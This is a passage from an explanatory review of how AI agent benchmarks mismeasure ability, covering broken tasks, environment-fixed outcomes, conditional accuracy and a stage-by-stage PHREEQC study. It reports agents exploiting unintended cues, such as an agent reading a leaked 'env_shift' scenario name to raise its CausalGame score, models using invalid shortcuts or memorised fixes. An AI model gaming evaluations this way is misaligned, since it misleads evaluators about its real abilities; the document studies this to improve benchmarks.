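EGA = raw accuracy × share of correct answers that are grounded

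For Haiku, this is 56% ≈ 87% × 64%.

The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models difficult science problems and had a panel of models judge whether each solution used an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking only that it fits. Three models each led on a different measure.

| Model | Raw accuracy | Correct without a shortcut, out of all answers (joint) | Correct without a shortcut, out of correct answers (conditional) |
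|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% | 91.8% |

These rankings are tentative. The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified. With roughly 320 solutions per model, gaps of a few points could also be due to chance.

An agent can't improve a joint score by having fewer episodes count. A conditional score can stay high even when most episodes are excluded from it. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a geochemistry benchmark, one model was right on 94.0% and 92.2% of its graded answers in two setups, but on only 23.5% and 47.0% of all questions. But a low joint score could mean either that the agent gets few answers right or that it gets them right without using the evidence.

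### Is it wrong to use prior knowledge?

A biologist would also be suspicious of a file in which PAX7 marks the lining of blood vessels. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* introduces BAISBench as a test of whether agents can combine data analysis with biological reasoning, so an agent that uses what it already knows about biology is arguably doing what the benchmark asks.

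Probability theory supports this objection up to a point. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, which tests whether an agent can recognize altered laws of physics, uses the standard rule for weighing evidence against prior belief:

log(posterior odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(prior odds)

Suppose that before opening the file, an agent considers PECAM1 a thousand times more likely than PAX7 to be the true marker. If the swapped data are a hundred times more likely under PAX7 than under PECAM1, then PECAM1 is still ten times more likely to be the true marker, and the agent should stick with it.

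The flipped data are also false. In one episode, Sonnet found that the gene RHO was most active in the eye's cone cells in the data, although it is known for its activity in rod cells. Sonnet concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. It was right that something was wrong with the column, because Zhang and Li had moved the values, but its answer counts as a failure under EGA. A similar objection applies to the tendon question, because editing a study's data doesn't change which marker the study used.

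Zhang and Li reply that EGA penalizes only a failure to respond to the data, not knowledge. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the dispute is over how much an agent should respond when its knowledge and the data conflict. Their observations are more persuasive. In most episodes where the agent kept its original answer after a flip, it never mentioned a conflict. The Claude agents also followed only 67% of flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, which is barely more than the 61% they followed overall.

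The withdrawal test largely avoids the problem, because an agent can answer from memory and still pass if it reports that the data are insufficient. In most episodes, the agents didn't report this. The answer format was partly responsible. When Zhang and Li added "insufficient data" as an answer option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal episodes and never when the data were intact.

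So a low EGA doesn't prove that an agent reasoned badly. High accuracy isn't evidence that it can analyze data either, because it may have recalled the answers. This matters for new research, where there is no answer to recall. As a precaution, *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) removes questions that models can answer from memory. This makes recall less likely but doesn't establish how an agent reached any particular answer.

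### A clue in a field name

Agents can also use evidence that a benchmark's designers never meant to supply. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones that must survive missions under hidden conditions. They test small batches, work out what is destroying the drones and submit a final design. Their score is the number of drones, out of 1,000, that survive. In one scenario, the conditions shift between the tests and the final mission.

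An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned of this shift from the experiment's name, which it found in a field when it queried the simulator. The name ended in "env_shift", so the agent concluded that the environment would change before the final mission. This inference was sensible, but it did not draw on any test results and was not the causal reasoning that the game was built to test.

The leak affected 13 models, which repeated the hidden scenario name in 20 to 62% of their final reports. In those episodes, survival was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues masked the name. GLM-5.1's survival was 94% before masking and 66% after. The 94% is hard to trust because it exceeds the 78 to 85% they calculate for the best possible designs. They collected their main results with the leak closed.

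Closing it did not make survival a good measure of understanding. Model judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7% of sessions. In the group of scenarios that includes the shift, just two episodes reached the highest survival tier, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

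## Failures and successes fixed by the environment

In CausalGame, a revealing field name helped agents score well without the reasoning that the designers wanted to test. A task's construction can also determine success or failure completely, however well the agent reasons. Such a result is called an environment-fixed outcome. For example, every agent fails a task that needs a dataset no longer online, and an agent that does nothing passes if the grader accepts an empty answer. The construction is everything around the agent, including the instructions, files, answer key, grader, computers, time limit and any simulated people it deals with.

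Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions a benchmark must meet to avoid such outcomes. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

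Environment-fixed outcomes have four main sources.

| Source | Usual outcome | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable or wrongly graded task | Failure | CORE-Bench Hard: a download link no longer works |
| Infrastructure or time limit | Failure | WebArena: limits on requests to its websites block agents |
| Simulated-user error | Failure | tau-Bench Airline: the simulated customer cancels a booking when it should ask for a certificate |
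| Shortcut that guarantees success | Success | tau-Bench Airline: an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of tasks |

Designers can also fix a failure on purpose, as in the rule-change experiment below, which forces one when the rule switches. Few of the accidental cases fix the outcome for every agent on every run. Most make one outcome very likely, or fix it only for agents that behave in a certain way.

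### Unsolvable and wrongly graded tasks

Nadgir and colleagues found 15 faulty tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark's original hardest level. Four were unsolvable because data or software was missing or because results varied from run to run. Three had unclear or mistaken questions, such as one that asked for the best accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one. One had a wrong answer key, which gave the lowest value on a graph's vertical axis when the question asked for the highest. The other seven had grading errors. In one of these, the paper's code writes an accuracy to a text file in full and to a figure in rounded form. The key contained the rounded number, so an agent that reported the more exact one failed.

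An answer key can pass a reasonable check and still be wrong. While the benchmark was being built, three runs of the code for one task gave the same answer. Several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies. Errors like these can add up. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict intervals around numeric answers led to a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench.

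### Infrastructure

WebArena tests agents on copies of common kinds of website. Its sites limited how many requests they accepted, which stopped agents from completing tasks. Missing software can have the same effect. In one cybersecurity evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

Infrastructure problems often affect some models more than others. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) moved seven benchmarks to a common scaffold while keeping each benchmark's rules for success. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Judging by the logs, most of the gain seems to have come from fewer parsing failures, in which the original scaffold could not interpret the model's action. On tau-Bench's retail tasks, the move reversed the order of two models. GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%,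 while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The common scaffold therefore creates some failures of its own, so a model's score on it is not the true score with infrastructure failures removed.

### Simulated users

In tau-Bench Airline, a customer service agent looks up and changes bookings in a database and must follow a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs of 13 models and judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors.

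On average, the models succeeded on all five attempts at 20.8% of the tasks. On the 25 sound tasks, the figure was 40.0%, so the original score understated their performance by nearly half. Since the sound and flawed halves are the same size, the average on the flawed tasks must have been

2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%

Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Dropping tasks because agents fail them would raise any score, so the case for excluding them depends on the manual check that followed. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks separately, and the two groups agreed on 41, judging 20 flawed and 21 sound. This agreement is good support for the main finding, but careful reviewers still disagree on the other nine tasks.

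The simulated customer made an error in each of three tasks with ambiguous instructions. It booked a new flight in one, confused the direction of a flight in another, and cancelled a booking in the third when it should have asked for a certificate. Kirgis and colleagues compared their own judgments with those of Amazon and two language models. All four judges flagged the confused direction, but only two flagged each of the other errors.

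A simulated customer may follow its instructions on one run and not on the next, so its errors can spoil a single episode, whereas a wrong answer key affects every episode of its task. Dropping a whole task because of the customer's errors would also discard the episodes in which it followed its instructions.

### Successes that require no ability

Some tau-Bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the Airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent does the same thing every time, so it should pass the same tasks on all five attempts. If both studies used the same tasks and grader, the empty agent would beat the 13 models'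 average of 20.8%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, without solving any tasks.

When an agent can pass a task by doing nothing, an active agent can still fail it by wrongly changing the ticket. A pass therefore shows at most that the agent avoided doing the wrong thing. Other shortcuts work only for an agent that finds them. Nadgir and colleagues describe a question about the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the label from the plotting software's default color order. The answer to another question is a number that an agent could get by counting certain rows in a data file, without running the paper's analysis.

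Of the 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks, 20 had shortcuts and 15 had errors. Four had both, so 31 tasks had at least one problem and 14 had none. Shortcuts tend to raise scores and errors tend to lower them, so a benchmark can have many of both and still produce a plausible total score.

### Why broken tasks matter more as agents improve

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable. Agent A solves 90% of the rest and agent B solves 98%. Their raw accuracies are

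A: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81.0%

B: 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%

A fails 19% of all tasks and B fails 11.8%. The unsolvable tasks account for ten percentage points of each, which is 53% of A's failures and 85% of B's. In general, if a share u of the tasks is unsolvable and an agent solves a share p of the others, then

unsolvable share of failures = u ÷ [u + (1 − u)(1 − p)]

With u at 10%, the share rises steeply as agents approach the ceiling.

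| Solved, of the sound tasks | Raw accuracy | Failures, of all tasks | Failures due to unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 18% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 31% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 53% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 11.8% | 85% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

As an agent improves, unsolvable tasks make up a larger share of its failures because their number is fixed. They also obscure the improvement. B makes one fifth as many errors as A on the sound tasks, but its overall failure rate is still 62% of A's.

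Guaranteed successes distort the scores of weak agents most. If every agent passes 10% of the tasks automatically, those tasks make up 53% of the successes of an agent that solves 10% of the remaining tasks, but only 10% of the successes of an agent that solves 98% of them.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The same arithmetic affects audits. Someone who audited only the tasks that agent B fails would find 85% of them broken, although only 10% of all tasks in the benchmark are broken.

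OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this kind. OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

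In 49 of these, the hidden tests require details that a correct solution does not need. For example, the tests for one task, a change to the Python code checker Pylint, import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that names the function differently fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description omits. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover three because the original programmers fixed all three together. The remaining seven have other flaws.

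The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. If the other 362 are sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is 82 ÷ 500, or 16.4%. It could be higher, because some of the unaudited tasks may also be flawed. Their tests are unlikely to reject most working solutions, since o3 solved these tasks consistently. But some of the tests may be too lenient, and an audit of often-failed tasks tends to miss that defect.

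An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks and passed everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Flawed tasks could therefore account for up to 65% of the failures at the earlier score and up to 86% at the later one. These are upper limits, because agents do pass some flawed tasks. Dong and colleagues compared ten leading agents and found only about 45 tasks that none of them solved, so together the agents must have passed at least 37 or so of the 82 flawed tasks.

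An agent can pass some tasks because it memorized the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning includes this parameter and roughly when Django introduced it, which suggests that the model memorized it during training. An agent that works only from the description will probably fail such a task.

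OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, retracted the recommendation after a second audit. AI agents investigated 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final judgments, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731). Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

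Both percentages are out of all 731 tasks, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%. Neither includes broken tasks that the filter missed. A broken task can still be passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of them, because it fails only 19.7% of all tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks by the engineers' count and in 4.1% by the AI-assisted review.

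OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, because these benchmarks grade its models. However, *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar defect in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 tasks, a test depends on a name or file path that the description does not give and the agent cannot infer. Sections of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without one.

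Ding's comparison also suggests that a flaw doesn't cause every failure on a flawed task. If the affected sections would have failed 48.4% of the time without the flaw, three fifths of their failures would have happened anyway. A flaw can also lower every agent's score without changing which agent comes first. Removing the affected tests shifted scores within individual projects but left the ranking of agents much the same.

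### Who is responsible for a timeout?

After repairing CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort by cause the 56 failures from ten agents with 39 episodes each. Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent had passed every task, so every failure was on a task that at least one agent could solve.

| Cause of failure | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
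| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Software dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading images or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout from a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
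| All | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

Timeouts make up 17 of the 56 failures. Counting all of them as environment-fixed gives 30% of all failures, while counting only those from slow processes gives 5%. It is often hard to decide which to count, because the agent may have chosen to start the slow process.

In one task, the agent has to use a paper's code to get a result about the sharing of political news. The code uses a statistics package that takes a long time to install, but this result doesn't require it. Opus 4.6 under OpenCode tried to compile part of the package, hit the time limit for a single command twice and then ran out of its 45 minutes. With the same total time under Claude Code, the model worked out which two scripts produced the result, ran only those and passed. The agent may not have been to blame for the slow compilation, but it could have avoided compiling anything.

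The environment fixes a timeout if even an agent that reasoned well from the same evidence could not have finished within the limit. This is a better test than asking what was running when time expired. On the political-news task, one such agent did finish, so the environment did not fix the outcome. If the required code alone takes longer than the limit, the environment fixes the failure, because no reasoning can help. Some cases are still unclear. In one episode, Opus 4.6 under Claude Code repaired the crash and computed the right AUC too late. Its reasoning was sound, but a more efficient agent might have finished.

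Rerunning a timed-out episode with more time does not show whether the agent or the environment used up the original time. An agent that keeps trying bad fixes may eventually hit on a good one, so a later success shows only that the original time was too short. Comparing scaffolds helps somewhat. Codex CLI had the same 45-minute limit and no timeouts, which suggests that the limit was usually adequate, although most of the episodes that timed out under the other scaffolds involved different models.

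### When failure becomes unavoidable

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for the moment in an episode when failure becomes unavoidable. They used tau-Bench, where the final state of the database determines the grade. For each failed episode, a program checked after every step whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the right database. The decisive step is the one that makes this impossible, such as cancelling the wrong booking when it can't be restored. Many failures have no decisive step, because the agent stops while success is still possible, often by handing the customer over to a human.

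On the Airline tasks, 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 34 failures (35.3%) had a verified decisive step, while none of Mistral-24B's 30 failures did. Naagarajan and Streif describe this as the result of changing only the agent, but their appendix indicates that the simulated customer changed too. GPT-4o played the customer for Llama, and Qwen2.5-32B played it for Mistral. They also ran Llama with Qwen2.5-32B as the customer, and 36.4% of those failures had a decisive step, so the change of customer is unlikely to explain the gap.

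The type of task also affects how episodes fail. In the same runs, only 2.3% of Llama's failures on retail tasks had a decisive step. Because the agent and the task both matter, a researcher can't assume that the proportions found for one agent's failures hold for another's.

The definition of "unavoidable" can matter even more. Naagarajan and Streif applied a similar check to 198 failures by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. They inserted the reference fix at each point in the episode and reran the tests. By this standard, 7.6% of the failures had become unavoidable before the end. The figure was 52.4% when they checked only whether the reference fix would still apply to the edited code.

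Their method also assumes the answer key is correct. It defines the right database as the one the key's actions produce from a fresh start, so every task counts as solvable at the beginning. This is a problem for the nine Airline tasks in which, according to Kirgis and colleagues, the key conflicts with the policy. An agent that follows the policy and refuses the customer's request will fail such a task, and the replay will show that success was still possible, as if the agent had given up.

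## Conditional accuracy and how it relates to the raw score

When a benchmark's construction settles some outcomes in advance, one remedy is to leave those episodes out and score the rest. An eligible episode is one that meets a stated condition for testing the ability in question. For example, the condition might be that the task's answer key is correct, or that the agent actually met the crash it was supposed to diagnose. Two ratios then describe each agent:

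eligibility rate = eligible episodes ÷ all episodes

conditional accuracy = correct eligible episodes ÷ eligible episodes

Readers need to know the condition to interpret a conditional accuracy figure, because the same episodes give different figures under different conditions. In the invented benchmark where agents A and B both scored 90%, B's conditional accuracy was 89% on all tasks except the broken ones and 0% on the tasks that required inference.

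### How the parts add up

Every correct episode is either eligible or ineligible, so

raw accuracy = (correct ineligible episodes ÷ all episodes) + (correct eligible episodes ÷ all episodes)

Multiplying and dividing the last term by the number of eligible episodes turns it into the eligibility rate times conditional accuracy. If the environment fixed the outcome of every ineligible episode, the correct ones among them are environment-fixed successes, and

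raw accuracy = share of environment-fixed successes + eligibility rate × conditional accuracy

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any agent on any benchmark. It still holds if some ineligible episodes could have either succeeded or failed, but the first term then includes every success outside the eligible set, even lucky guesses.

The equation also gives the range of possible raw scores. If 10% of episodes are fixed successes, 10% are fixed failures and 80% are eligible, raw accuracy must lie between 10% and 90%, however well or badly the agent reasons. A ten-point gain in conditional accuracy then raises raw accuracy by only eight points.

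Two agents can tie on the raw score while differing in both eligibility and conditional accuracy. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks on copies of websites. The grader passes every agent on 10 of the tasks. Agent B requests pages faster than A, and the sites' request limits block it on 30 of the other tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed successes | 10 | 10 |
| Blocked by request limits | 0 | 30 |
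| Eligible episodes | 90 | 60 |
| Correct eligible episodes | 54 | 54 |
| Conditional accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Raw accuracy | 64% | 64% |

A: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%

B: 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 64%

Neither agent is preferable if the sites have to be used as they are, but B is probably the better choice for someone who can lift the request limits. If B did as well on the 30 blocked tasks as on the other 60, it would score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 91%. But the blocked tasks may be harder, since tasks that need many pages are most likely to hit the limit.

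The split can have more than two groups. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted the turns of web-search agents by whether the evidence found so far was poor, partial or good. They then expressed a reasoning score as the average of the three groups' scores, weighted by each group's share of turns. They also found that agents trained for search answered correctly 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence. If every answer fell into one of these two groups, raising the share with good evidence from half to three quarters would raise an agent's overall accuracy from 20.0% to 25.8%, even if the agent became no better at using evidence.

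### Eligibility set by the task

Some conditions depend only on the task, so the same tasks count for every agent. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used such a condition to clean up PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the set of 200 multiple-choice geochemistry questions that agents answer by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Before scoring any agent, the researchers ran every question through the simulator and kept the 158 for which it printed a stable value that matched the keyed option and no other. Of the 42 they dropped, 17 depended on a numerically unstable value, nine lacked units, one had a wrong key, and the rest had other faults, such as a missing question. The agents' results played no part in the selection. The questions' author agreed that all 42 were defective.

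In one run, GPT-5.4 answered 145 of the 200 questions correctly, including 119 of the 158 sound ones. It therefore got 26 of the 42 defective questions right as well:

13.0% + 79.0% × 75.3% = 72.5%

An agent can still answer a defective question correctly. If the question lacks units, for example, the agent can guess the intended ones and choose the keyed option. Dropping the 42 questions raised most agents' scores by a few points and left their ranking unchanged.

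Dropping every task that no agent passes, without this checking, can remove valid tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined the records from building a new version of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. For 78 of these, the task author's own solution still worked and the task passed validity checks. The other 47 needed repair or exclusion, or remained unresolved.

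### Eligibility that depends on the agent

Other conditions depend on what the agent did during the episode, so different agents are eligible on different tasks. One such condition is that the agent submitted an answer. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) introduced reasoning-eligible accuracy, which uses a more complex condition of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues gave agents the simulator's report in two ways. With inline delivery, the report appeared directly in the agent's context, with the middle cut out if it was very long. With table-of-contents delivery, the agent received an index of the report's sections and had to open the ones it wanted. Gemini 3 Flash is the model mentioned earlier that was usually right when it gave an answer but had low raw scores. On the 158 sound questions, it submitted 85 gradable answers with inline delivery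 and got 79 right. With the table of contents, it submitted 46 and got 44 right. An episode without a gradable answer can't be correct, so the first term of the equation is zero:

Inline: 53.8% × 92.9% = 50.0%

Table of contents: 29.1% × 95.7% = 27.8%

The raw score fell by nearly half because the agent submitted fewer answers, although those it submitted were as accurate as before. Opening the report section by section took more steps. In the logs, the agent used up its 24 steps without answering in 80 of these episodes, compared with 33 when the report was delivered inline. It gave its answer in a chat message instead of the required file in another 30 section-by-section episodes and 40 inline ones.

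The two conditional accuracies come from different sets of questions, and the 46 that Gemini answered with the table of contents may have been easier. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) points out, for a related measure, that selecting episodes by their outcome changes the population that a score describes.

### A chain of stages

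Many tasks have several stages, and an agent reaches each one only by completing those before it. In *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), for example, an agent has to leave a building, travel outdoors, find the entrance to another building and locate an object inside. If N₀ is the number of episodes and Nₖ is the number that complete the first k stages, then

success rate at stage k = Nₖ ÷ Nₖ₋₁

Each stage's rate is a conditional accuracy whose eligible episodes are those that completed all earlier stages. Multiplying the rates gives the share of episodes that completed every stage, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The stages need not be independent, because each rate is calculated only over episodes that succeeded at the earlier stages.

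Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes. It leaves the building in 80, gets across in 40, finds the entrance in 30 and finds the object in 15. The success rates for the four steps, each measured only on the episodes that reached that step, are 80%, 50%, 75% and 50%. Their product is 15%, the share of all episodes in which the agent finds the object. If the agent had never found the entrance, the rate for finding the object would be undefined, not zero, because no episode would have tested that step.

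The outdoor stage ended 40 episodes, which is 40% of all episodes, 47% of the 85 failures and 50% of the 80 episodes that reached the stage. The stage's share of failures therefore does not directly measure how hard it is. *I2O2I-Nav* recommends publishing the counts with the rates and stating whether a share refers to all episodes or only to failures.

### Re-running 11,007 simulator calls

Zhang and colleagues used a chain to find out why some agents lost accuracy with the table of contents. One of their questions asks for the pH after adding a little sulfuric acid to pure water, with options 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The simulator's report prints the correct value, 2.751. An agent can also have the simulator write selected results to a second file in a format the agent chooses, where the same value appears as 2.75065. In one table-of-contents episode, GPT-5.1 never opened the report.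 It read 2.75065 in the second file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

The study defines three stages for the 137 questions with numerical answers.

| Stage | Eligible episodes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Build | All | One of the agent's simulations printed the correct value |
| Exposure | Those that passed build | The correct value appeared in something the agent read |
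| Closure | Those that passed exposure | The agent chose the correct option |

An agent can also choose the correct option without having seen the correct value, so

accuracy = build × exposure × closure + unsupported correct answers

In the pH example, the agent passed build and exposure but failed closure. The wrong answer alone does not show this, because an agent with a faulty simulation might also have chosen 2.750.

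Labels like these usually require a person or a language model to judge each log, but PHREEQC makes that unnecessary because the same input always produces the same results. Zhang and colleagues used the logs of 5,773 episodes to rebuild each input file as it was when the agent ran it, then ran the files again, making 11,007 simulator calls in total. This recovered everything the agent had computed, including results it never opened. A program then searched for the correct value in the simulator's output and in the text the agent had received. To check the re-runs, they compared the last one in each of 5,009 episodes with the saved report. The two were identical in 4,971 episodes and differed only in the order of the lines in the other 38.

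The search can still make mistakes because it matches numbers without checking what they refer to. For example, if the correct pH also appears at a different reaction step, the program may count the wrong simulation as a success. The researchers read 58 of the numerical episodes by hand and agreed with the program's label on 52. Five of the six disagreements were of this type. The main results still held on the 93 questions whose correct value appears only once in the reference report.

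### One gain and two losses

GPT-5.4's raw score hardly revealed any problem with the table of contents. The table below gives its results for both deliveries, in percentages.

| Delivery | Raw accuracy | Build | Exposure | Closure | Product of the stages | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 76.6 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 6.6 |
| Table of contents | 73.4 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 64.9 | 8.5 |

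With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 computed the correct value more often (build), but it was less likely to see the value (exposure) and less likely to answer with it (closure). The change in build alone would have raised the product of the three rates from 70.0% to 76.0%, while the changes in exposure and closure alone would have lowered it to 59.8%. Because these effects partly cancel, raw accuracy fell by only 3.2 points.

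Even that small drop may be due to chance. Another inline run scored 70.9%, and when Zhang and colleagues pooled all runs, the table of contents scored 0.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +5.7. Someone who looked only at raw accuracy could reasonably conclude that the choice of delivery didn't affect this agent's performance.

Shapley values divide the change among the stages. The method switches each rate from its inline value to its table-of-contents value, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. On the numerical questions, the effects are +4.1 points for build, −2.6 for exposure, −7.2 for closure and +1.3 for unsupported answers, for a total of −4.4. Using the rounded rates in the table gives the same closure loss but larger effects for build (+5.5) and exposure (−3.5). The interval for the build gain also extends to zero. The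 closure loss, with an interval from −11.1 to −4.2, is therefore better established than the build and exposure effects.

The leftover column estimates the share of unsupported correct answers. It is approximate because raw accuracy covers all 158 questions, while the stage rates cover only the 137 numerical ones. In most of these cases, the agent guessed or, when its own result matched none of the options, chose the nearest one. These are not environment-fixed successes, since the agent could easily have guessed wrong. The share can be much larger for other configurations, such as GPT-5.1 with inline delivery, where the same subtraction leaves 16.8 of the 65.8 points of raw accuracy, so about a quarter of the correct answers did not come from a correct value.

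### Telling the agent which file to read

Stage rates show where episodes fail but not why. The logs suggested an explanation for the closure loss. With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% of episodes and usually relied on its own file instead. It answered correctly 99.4% of the time when it saw the correct value as printed in the report, compared with 75.2% when it saw the value only with extra digits.

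Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling the agent, in an added instruction, that the report was the authoritative source and that it should copy the value exactly as printed. GPT-5.4 then read at least part of the report in every episode. Its closure rose from 89.0% to 99.0%, while build stayed about the same, at 78.5%. Its raw accuracy reached 81.6%, 7.8 points above its average across all table-of-contents runs (95% interval 2.2 to 13.6). GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also reached about 99% closure.

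To test whether the agents only needed a reminder about rounding, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 a different instruction, which told them to round to the nearest value instead of cutting off digits. Closure was about 82% for both agents, no better than without the instruction. When cutting off digits led to a wrong option, they still chose that option in 31 of 44 cases. The main problem was therefore which file they read, and the instruction to use the report corrected it without improving their arithmetic.

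### Continuing from the same point

Comparing closure rates between ordinary runs can be misleading because the agent may write different simulations under the two deliveries, so the episodes that reach closure may involve different questions. The closure rates could then differ even if the agent handled every value equally well under both deliveries, because one delivery's episodes contained easier values.

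To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues returned to an inline run of GPT-5.2 and stopped each episode just after its first successful simulation, before the agent received the result. This gave them a checkpoint for 131 of the 137 numerical questions, since no simulation had succeeded in the other six. They then continued each episode from its checkpoint with inline delivery and, separately, with the table of contents. Both continuations had the same history, files, system prompt, reading tools and number of remaining turns. The agent could read files and submit an answer but could not run another simulation.

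The comparison is fair because both deliveries start with the same simulation results on the same questions. The researchers had already chosen the questions, so the agent's later choices can't affect which ones count. They chose them only by whether a simulation had run successfully, not by whether it gave the right value or whether the agent originally answered correctly.

Over three repetitions, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with inline delivery (71.2%) and 243 of 393 with the table of contents (61.8%). This is a loss of 9.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 14.5. The estimated loss in the ordinary runs was similar, at 7.9 points, but not statistically significant after a correction for testing five models.

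The replay also illustrates the original equation. The frozen report contained the correct value for 84 of the 131 questions, or 252 continuations per delivery. If these are the eligible episodes, the published percentages imply the following counts.

| Frozen report | Continuations per delivery | Correct, inline | Correct, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the correct value | 252 | 236 (93.7%) | 211 (83.7%) |
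| Does not contain it | 141 | 44 (31.2%) | 32 (22.7%) |
| All | 393 | 280 (71.2%) | 243 (61.8%) |

Inline: 11.2% + 64.1% × 93.7% = 71.2%

Table of contents: 8.1% + 64.1% × 83.7% = 61.8%

The eligibility rate is the same by construction, so it can't explain any of the loss. About two thirds of the loss comes from questions where the correct value was in the report. On the other questions, the agent did about as well as random guessing among four options, although the value may sometimes have been in another file.

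The result covers only GPT-5.2 and only what happens after the first successful simulation. An agent that is free to run more simulations might detect and correct a problem. The replay shows that delivery alone can reduce this agent's accuracy, but the loss could be larger or smaller in normal use.

### Evidence acquired, retained and ignored

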